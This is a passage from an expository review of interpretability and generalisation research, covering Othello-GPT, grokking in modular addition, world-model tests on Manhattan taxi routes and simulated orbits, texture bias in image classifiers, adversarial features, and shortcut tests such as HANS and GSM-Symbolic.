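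Researchers disagree about whether Othello-GPT has learned one general flipping rule. The rule is the same everywhere on the board, so a network that had learned it once could apply it to any square. A network with separate rules for each region has to learn each one from examples, and may fail in rare cases that its rules don't cover. Lin and colleagues suggest that separate rules could explain why Othello-GPT still makes a few illegal predictions when a simple program would make none.

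Readers of their report raised two objections. First, even an ordinary program that loops over the board carries out a long series of local checks when it runs. Second, if a short description could generate all of the network's local rules, those rules would amount to an algorithm whose steps run in parallel. The neuron studies describe neurons one at a time, so they cannot show whether such a description exists.

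The other objection is that Othello-GPT cannot run the obvious general algorithm, which is to update the board move by move. This takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers and cannot feed its finished board for one move into the early layers for the next. This is a good reason not to attribute the local rules to the data, since a network with a different design might learn a more general method from the same games.

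### Grokking

In modular addition, a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. In a typical experiment, such as the one in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), a small transformer trains on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and is tested on the rest.

Training accuracy soon approaches 100% as the network memorises its examples. Accuracy on the other pairs stays low for many more training steps, then suddenly rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

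*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes what a network of this kind had learned. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation:

1. It converts each input, a and b, into the cosine and sine of an angle, 2πka/p and 2πkb/p. The whole number k, called a frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wrap around the circle.
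2. It combines these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, with the identities from school trigonometry. For the cosine, this is cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total gets the highest probability.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At c = 2, the angle is 2πk(9 − 2)/7 = 2πk, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 for every k. All other answers fall short at every frequency:

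| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one frequency would be too imprecise for larger p, because the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high. With p = 113 and k = 1, they score 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores makes the right answer stand out. The transformers that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied used three to eight frequencies.

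According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts of the general algorithm form gradually before the sudden rise in test accuracy, while the network still relies on memorised answers. These answers add noise that spoils the algorithm's results, and test accuracy jumps only when training removes them.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes a reason for the switch from memorising to using the algorithm. The network learns to memorise faster than it learns the algorithm, but the algorithm can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Many training procedures include weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, so training favours the algorithm over time.

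This explanation resembles the description-length argument. Each answer modulo 113 carries about 6.8 bits, so memorising 3,830 of them takes about 26,000 bits. Every further pair adds to that total, while the algorithm stays the same length. The explanation also fits the observation in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) that grokking happens faster when the network trains on a larger share of the pairs.

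Modular addition is one of the clearest known cases of a network finding hidden structure, but the network learned a different procedure from the one that generated its data. The program that generated the examples added two whole numbers and took the remainder. The network's procedure gives the same answers for numbers from 0 to 112, but the network cannot represent numbers outside that range.

### Heuristics for arithmetic in language models

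Large language models can often add numbers correctly too, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that they do it with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron that promotes certain answers under certain conditions. For example, one neuron promotes the tokens 5, 005 and 05 most strongly, and the paper classes it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6.

Rules like this can give an exact answer when they overlap. Suppose that one neuron promotes all answers from 40 to 49 when the two numbers are near 20, and another promotes all answers that end in 3 when the last digits are 7 and 6. Neither neuron computes the sum, but for 17 + 26, the only answer they both promote is 43.

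The trigonometric algorithm also combines several imprecise estimates. But each of its frequencies applies the same formula to every pair of numbers, so the algorithm works equally well on pairs that were not in the training set. A heuristic applies only to cases that meet its condition, and the model can fail on cases that too few heuristics cover.

Training conditions may explain much of the difference. The small transformer is trained on only one kind of problem, thousands of times. Sums make up a small part of a language model's training text, so learning a general method for addition would lower its total loss very little. Its tokeniser may also split the digits of numbers in different ways.

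### When training produces an algorithm

More recent studies of modular addition suggest that the general method does not depend on a convenient input format. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) presented the numbers to an image-generating network as pictures. When each number always had the same picture, the network also grokked and combined periodic features through trigonometric identities.

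The details of a network's solution depend on its design and training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for p = 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings also produced different internal circuits. The paper proposes that these different circuits all implement a single abstract algorithm. If that is right, studies that compare circuits in detail will tend to overstate how much the networks' solutions differ.

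A network's design can also stop memorising from competing with learning the rule. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* restricts the network's internal geometry, or forces the network to treat a + b and b + a alike, to take away the freedom it would use to memorise. The paper reports faster generalisation on addition. But the researchers chose these restrictions because they already knew what the solution looks like, which is rarely possible for driving or language.

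The sudden jump in test accuracy may be less clear in harder versions of the task. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), the jump became less marked as the number of inputs to add rose from two to five.

The number of steps a task requires also matters. In the cellular-automaton experiments described earlier, transformers apparently found the short rule only when they could write out intermediate rows, which is consistent with the Othello-GPT results. A model that must answer in one pass may have to use many parallel rules, even when the data follow a simple one.

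However, a fixed number of layers does not rule out all multi-step computation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, and found that its network represents good future moves and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends on them. Leela's network receives the current board directly, so it does not need to use most of its layers to work out where the pieces are, as Othello-GPT does.

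## Experiments with known worlds: accurate predictions without an accurate map

Othello-GPT represents the state of the board when it predicts moves. Researchers have also trained transformers on street routes and planetary orbits, where they knew the true map or law. Some of these models predicted almost without error, but their outputs implied inconsistent maps or laws. The implications for learning by prediction depend on what caused these failures.

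### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the streets as a network of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 links, each labelled with a compass direction. The model was trained without a map, on examples that each consist of a start, a destination, a list of directions such as "north, east, east", and an end marker.

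The researchers made three training sets: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that are shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks through the streets. For each set, they trained transformers with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters and kept the one that predicted held-out routes better.

The models then had to find routes between pairs of points that were not in the training data. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. The most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. A linear probe also identified the current junction from the activations at least 91% of the time.

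A high share of legal next turns is weak evidence that a model has a map, because a model without one can also score high if most turns are legal in most places. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### Two tests of coherence

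The researchers based stricter tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states. In such a system, two histories lead to the same state if and only if the same continuations are legal after both. Here, a state is a junction together with a destination.

The compression test checks whether the model treats the same state alike:

1. Pick a junction and a destination, and two different routes of equal length that lead to the junction.
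2. Give the model one route and let it generate 30 complete continuations, using only turns to which it gives a probability above 1%.
3. Give it the other route and check that every turn in those continuations still has a probability above 1%.
4. If any turn falls below the threshold, the model fails for this pair of routes.

The distinction test checks whether it separates different states:

1. Pick two different states and a route to each.
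2. Using the true map, list the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not the other.
3. Calculate recall, the share of these that the model accepts after the one route and rejects after the other.
4. Calculate precision by starting from the model instead. Of the continuations that separate the two routes according to the model, this is the share that really do so on the map.

Suppose that a town has five junctions. One-way streets run east from A to B, south from A to C, east from C to D and east from D to E. A two-way street connects B with D, which lies to its south. All trips go from A to E, and a model makes these predictions:

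| Turns so far | Junction | Legal turns | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | East, south | East 50%, south 50% |
| East | B | South | South 100% |
| South | C | East | East 100% |
| East, south | D | East, north | East 60%, north 40% |
| South, east | D | East, north | East 100% |

The model gives no probability to any illegal turn, so its next-turn accuracy is perfect. But it allows the continuation "north, south, east" for a car that reached D through B and not for one that came through C, so it fails the compression test. In effect, the model has two versions of D, and only one has a street going north. If roadworks closed the street from D to E, the model would have no way out for the car that came through C. The distinction test on B and C misses this problem because the model correctly allows east only at C.

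The model trained on random walks had a similar pattern of results:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with random street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The true map would score 1 on every test. A single turn anywhere in 30 continuations can cause a failure, so a compression score of 0.50 does not mean that half of the model's map is wrong. The random-walk model scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after each pair of routes, and its inconsistencies showed up further along the route.

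Distinction recall is an unfair measure for the models trained on shortest routes. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, and the test would count this as a failure to recognise the street. Their poor compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest way to a destination doesn't depend on how the car reached the junction. But the test reaches junctions by random walks, and these models were trained on few such routes.

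### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm keeps the junctions in their real places and uses real streets as long as a route follows them. When a route takes a turn that does not exist, the algorithm adds the street that allows the largest number of the route's later turns.

The researchers used 6,400 routes between randomly chosen points. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes were invalid, far more than on its original test. The map reconstructed from these routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added such errors to the same share of routes from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to the real Manhattan.

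They then tested whether the models could cope with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a randomly chosen legal one, always leaving a possible way to the destination. This is the share of trips that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with random street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
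| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes used for training average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips include at least one. Roughly that share failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made a trip fail. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so this model's training data had no examples of how to recover from one. The random-walk model performed well with frequent detours, even though its map was incoherent.

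### Reading a model's assumptions from small datasets

Tests that compare exact states do not carry over directly to planets, because positions and speeds vary continuously. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on orbits, introduced a test of inductive bias, the kinds of rule a learner tends to choose when many rules fit its examples. A model that has learned how a system works should use the system's true state to extrapolate from a small new dataset.

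The method is easiest to follow in their simplest experiment, in which an agent moves along a line of five positions:

1. Train a model to predict the next step (left, right or stay) in long random sequences.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1. Label 100 sequences according to where they end, and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Have the fine-tuned model label new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. Measure how consistently sequences that end at the same position get the same label, and how well the labels separate different positions.

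The transformer's top prediction for the next step was always legal. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different ones. An LSTM, an older design that carries a memory forward from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer confused positions more often when they allowed the same next steps, as the three middle positions do. A model can predict a legal next step without telling those three apart, but it needs to track them to get later steps right.

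### Orbits without Newton's law

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. The positions, recorded weekly or every six months, came to 20 billion tokens. The team trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position by choosing among 7,000 bins for each coordinate. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

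They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets, each with a different linear function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

A more concrete test used the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on forces from 9,000 solar systems, plus two known values from each of 1,000 test systems. They applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits the data, to five samples of the model's predictions. It returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For comparison, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour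 method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on piecemeal heuristics and extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for separate laws is weak. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, so the formulas may differ only because no short formula fits its predictions. Still, the model clearly did not apply Newton's law.

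The planet's mass is a possible confounder. Heavy and light planets follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so the recorded positions contain very little information about the planet's mass. The two known forces given for each test system partly make up for the missing information. The researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses. The formula recovered from that model, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

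They ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each got 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most results were poor, even though the models' training text included a lot of physics.

A model with a low inductive-bias score can still have learned something it can reuse. In the same study, a transformer pretrained on Othello moves judged which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without pretraining, although pretraining did not improve its inductive-bias scores for the board.

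### What caused the failures

In principle, prediction is enough to recover a map. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole system if, after every possible history, it allows exactly the legal next tokens. Their experiments measured whether the most probable token was legal on sampled histories, which is a weaker test.

Next-token training can produce a nearly coherent world model. In one study, an Othello model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, so a failure in one experiment may come from the data or the training set-up.

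Greater variety in the data probably helped the taxi models. The random-walk set had about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest routes, so its size could also explain the better results. But the model selected for the routes with random street lengths had no better a compression score than the shortest-routes model, even though it was much larger and its training set had 14 times as many tokens. More data and a larger model were not enough without more varied routes. The Othello comparison is less informative because there were also far fewer championship games.

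The taxi models may also have trained too briefly. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that one pass through the random walks, as in the original study, was not enough for performance to settle, so they used six. A transformer can look back at every earlier turn, so ordinary training does little to make it summarise them in one place. Their method, NextLat, changes the training target by adding a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next turn. This pushes each state to contain everything needed to predict the rest of the route.

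| Training target | Compression | Valid trips with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns ahead (MTP) | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several turns ahead (JTP) | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next turn and next internal state (NextLat) | 0.71 | 95% |

Teoh and colleagues changed the pairs of points used for testing, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier 0.50 and 74%. NextLat had the best compression score, and the false streets in its reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local, but it still fell well short of the true map. Compression is also an unreliable guide to how well a model handles detours. In the table, JTP scored half as much as ordinary training on compression but did slightly better with detours.

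*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem with the orbits to tokenisation. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so before training, neighbouring positions are as unrelated as distant ones. In the published orbit model, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and it turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. The model still predicted positions very well, so it may have stored them in a less direct form.

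In smaller experiments with sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map of positions. Here too, enlarging the model by making its vectors longer helped far less than reducing the number of bins from 7,000 to 128.

Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and had transformers predict coordinates directly. Small errors at first built up until the planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this, and the models then predicted better than those with bins. But they still did not represent the force accurately. That depended on how many past positions they received:

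| Past positions available | Ellipse's shape and orientation (R²) | Force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model represented Kepler's ellipse for the planet's orbit when given 100 past positions, and Newton's force when given only two. The ellipse is also hidden structure, since its parameters determine the whole orbit and appear nowhere in the data, although Liu and colleagues treat it as mere curve-fitting. Models given more past positions predicted more accurately, so the ellipse went with lower error even though it is the less fundamental description.

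The setup helps explain the result for two positions. Over a short interval, the next position is roughly a straight-line continuation of the last two plus a correction proportional to the force, so a model that sees only those two positions has to compute something close to that correction to predict well. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They also simulated one planet at a time around a sun of fixed mass, whereas the original suns varied tenfold in mass, which two positions do not reveal. Their evidence comes from linear probes, which cannot show that the model would use Newton's law to extend a small new dataset.

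### Simulating text environments

Language models can also learn to simulate an environment in which someone else acts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict an environment's next text response from the history of actions and responses. Three environments, which covered household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and text adventures (TextWorld), had fixed rules. The other two, an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench), were more open-ended.

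| Environment | Exact next response, 7-billion-parameter model | Training examples at which accuracy levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | about 20,000 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | about 20,000 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | about 20,000 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | about 70,000 |
| StableToolBench | 48.9% | not by 160,000 |

TextWorld's score is a lower limit on accuracy, because different wordings can describe the same state. Models with 1.5 billion parameters already captured most of the structured environments, while larger models kept improving on the open-ended ones. Scores for ALFWorld and SciWorld were high partly because the model received a full description of the starting state, whereas the taxi models had to infer the street map from routes alone.

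To see whether small errors added up, the researchers let AI agents act inside the simulator and replayed their actions in the real environment. They then divided the replays' success rate by the agents' normal success rate. The average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but 0.67 in WebShop, where the simulator had to invent search results. Starting from real search results raised one agent's WebShop ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. An incoherent simulator could still score well, because the ratios measure whether a simulation is useful for a task, not whether it gives the same continuations after equivalent histories.

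Varied behaviour in the training data mattered here too. Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 runs by a single capable agent, GPT-4o, and another on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that was not among the four, the ratio was 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second, although both figures rest on few successes. Averaged across all four agents left out of training, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91. Runs by one capable agent contain few of the mistakes that weaker agents make, just as the shortest taxi routes contain no wrong turns.

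## Altered-input tests: what image and text models rely on

Photographs and ordinary text have no known set of rules to compare a model with, so researchers alter the input to find out what the model relies on. A model that uses the meaning should give the same answer when they change only a surface regularity, and a different answer when they keep the surface and change the meaning. Many of the best-known tests date from 2017 to 2019, so their scores describe models that are now several generations old.

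### Filtering pictures

Jo and Bengio used two filters to alter the pictures in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. The first filter blurred each picture by removing every frequency above a cut-off. The second removed about 10% of the frequencies, chosen at random, and removed the same ones from every picture. They tuned both filters so that people could still recognise the objects.

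They then trained a 200-layer convolutional network on each version and tested it on all of them. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Training pictures | Unfiltered test | Blurred test | Randomly filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Blurred | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The third row has the largest gap, 28.3 percentage points, but the first two rows show more about what the network used. A network trained on blurred pictures did well on both blurred and sharp ones, so the broad areas of light and dark are enough to classify most of these objects. The network trained on sharp pictures could have relied on those areas too, but it came to depend on fine detail, and its error more than quadrupled when that detail was removed.

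The pattern was similar on SVHN, but the largest gap was only 7.9 points. Adding layers barely helped, since a 92-layer network had the same largest gap on CIFAR-10.

The filters also add visible artefacts, so some errors may come from these unfamiliar patterns rather than from missing detail. Jo and Bengio claim that people can still recognise the objects, but they support this with sample pictures rather than a measurement of human accuracy. They also doubt that the network trained on all three versions learned any concepts, and suggest that some other alteration might open a new gap. The test can therefore expose reliance on a surface regularity without being able to establish that a network has learned a concept.

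### Texture against shape

Many tests of this kind use pictures unlike those the network was trained on, which makes poor results hard to interpret. Networks trained on photographs do badly on silhouettes and line drawings, but this could be because their training data contained none. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet.

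Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time, with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used design. All four had classified the original object and texture pictures correctly, so they could recognise a normal cat, but they gave more weight to texture than to shape.

Texture predicts ImageNet categories well. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show the shape of most objects, still ranked the right category in its top five for 70.0% of test pictures. Geirhos and colleagues compare the preference for texture to Occam's razor, since training does little to make a network learn more when texture is enough to classify the pictures. This preference is the simplicity bias described earlier.

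To remove the incentive, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. On this dataset, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose shape 81% of the time in the conflict test. It also transferred much better to the other dataset than the ordinary network did:

| Training pictures | Top-five accuracy on ImageNet | Top-five accuracy on repainted pictures |
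|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Repainted | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The texture preference therefore came from the data, not from an inability of convolutional networks to use shape. The network trained on repainted pictures also performed better under noise, contrast changes and several other distortions, none of which were in its training data. The exception was blurring, where it did worse than the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain much fine detail and that the network had learned to rely on sharp edges. A network can thus pass the conflict test while becoming more vulnerable to the kind of filter that Jo and Bengio used.

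### Predictive features that people cannot see

People can see texture, but they can barely see the changes in adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered to make a network misclassify them. Such misclassifications led Jo and Bengio to doubt that networks learn concepts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the small changes alter patterns that actually predict the category.

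They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the most damaging small change δ that an adversary may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training does not discourage such features, because it rewards anything that predicts the class.

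To test whether non-robust features are useful on real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies the picture as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the picture "cat" and put it in the new training set.
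4. Train a new network on these pictures only, then test it on real, unaltered pictures with their true labels.

In a second version, the new class followed a fixed rule. For example, every dog might be labeled a cat. The visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong class, so a network that learned them would classify real dogs as cats.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
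|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Slightly changed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Slightly changed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%. A little of the accuracy with random labels could come from visible features, because Gabriel Goh showed in a reply that the small changes can slightly strengthen these too. That cannot explain the accuracy in the last row, where the visible features were misleading.

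Jo and Bengio contrasted superficial cues with real concepts, but the invisible patterns in this experiment are real regularities in the data, since they also hold in pictures that neither network had seen. When a small alteration breaks a classifier, the classifier may therefore have learned the training distribution correctly but used different patterns from those a person would use. Such patterns are surface regularities but not necessarily shortcuts. The experiment cannot show whether they hold beyond these collections of pictures, because the test and training pictures came from the same ones. Some patterns could be properties of the animals, and others could result from how people took, chose or compressed the photographs.

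Later work limits the claim in two ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard. If such features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds exist. A failure on an adversarial example therefore does not, by itself, identify a real pattern in the data.

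### Training a network to ignore texture

If researchers know which cue they want a network to ignore, they can try to remove it during training. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) added a component that captures how often particular brightness values occur next to each other, which describes texture but carries little information about the object. On four collections of digits, the component's output identified the collection with 74% accuracy but the digit with only 16%, where guessing would give 10%.

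The full network makes predictions from both the picture and this texture description. The training procedure then uses linear regression to subtract the part of those predictions that the texture description alone could explain, and trains the network on what remains. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, the researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 70.2%. It rose most on cartoons, from 63.1% to 69.7%, and hardly changed on photographs.

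A smaller experiment shows that the method can also lower accuracy. It used pictures of office objects from three sources, two of which (a webcam and a better camera) had similar backgrounds. The method raised accuracy from 11.2% to 14.7% when the test pictures came from the source with different backgrounds, but lowered it when they came from either of the other two, in one case from 40.5% to 34.3%. Wang and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the method worked, because the backgrounds had been helping. But a user whose backgrounds never change would be better off with the ordinary network. The method also needs someone to decide in advance that texture is superficial. In addition, the texture component picks up a little information about the object, which training then removes along with the texture.

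### Word overlap in inference

Text models also use shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models solved this task with three simple rules, so they wrote a test, HANS, in which each rule often fails (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019).

| Rule: the first sentence implies... | Example where the rule fails |
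|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The nurse was helped by the pilot" does not imply "The nurse helped the pilot" |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The nurse near the pilot slept" does not imply "The pilot slept" |
| any complete grammatical part of it | "If the nurse slept, the pilot left" does not imply "The nurse slept" |

Four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, scored well on its test set and on the HANS examples where the rules give the right answer. Where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, was wrong on every pair in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

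BERT very probably had the grammatical information it needed, because it had done well on separate tests that require telling subjects from objects. But the training set, MNLI, rarely required that information. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 had "not" or a similar word in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them by adding a local rule about negation.

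Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set mostly fixed the problem, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI itself rose slightly. To check whether the models had just memorised the new sentence patterns, the researchers left some patterns out. BERT did well on several of these, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". But it got none of the passive sentences right when the correct answer was "implies", probably because most passive sentences in its training set had the opposite answer. The extra data seems to have taught BERT to associate passive sentences with that answer.

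### Altered mathematics problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that may have appeared in language models' training data. It turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same steps, making 50 new test sets. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was near the top of the range of scores on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

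Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasize the variation between the 50 sets. The gap between the best and worst sets exceeded 12 points for one model and reached about 15 for another. Chance can explain a gap of this size, since a model with an 85% chance of solving each problem would typically score about 16 points higher on its best set of 100 than on its worst. The drop in scores from the original problems is better evidence, and it suggests that some models had seen the originals. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, that drop was negligible.

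A second test added a clause that looks relevant but has no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% in the worst case and significantly for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Most models improved little when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

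Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the problems in the training data contained only necessary information. If so, "use every number" was a reliable rule for those problems but failed when the extra clause was added. They also conclude more broadly that language models cannot reason formally and instead imitate steps from their training data. The experiment supports the narrower explanation better, because a model that only imitated familiar solutions should also have struggled when the numbers changed, and GPT-4o did not. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform.

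### Tigers' stripes and car radios

"Tigers are striped" and "cars have radios" have the same grammatical form, and both are generally true. But people think that tigers have stripes because they are tigers, while cars merely happen to have radios. Psychologists call the first kind of property principled and the second statistical. Some have argued that nobody could learn this difference from associations, because nothing in the form of the sentence marks it.

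Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models had learned from text to distinguish properties that things have because of the kind of thing they are from properties that are only generally true of them. They asked 84 people to rate 208 statements about such properties from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and the claim that they have wings because they are airplanes scored 2.6. The claim that airplanes have passengers scored 1.8, but the claim that they have passengers because they are airplanes scored only 0.6.

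Prevalence is a confounder, because principled properties also tend to be more common. A model that used only how often airplanes have wings or passengers would separate many of the pairs correctly. Hu and colleagues therefore asked people how likely each thing is to have each property, and included the answers in a regression to test whether a model's ratings still distinguish the two kinds of property when prevalence is equal. People's ratings distinguished them almost as well with this control as without it.

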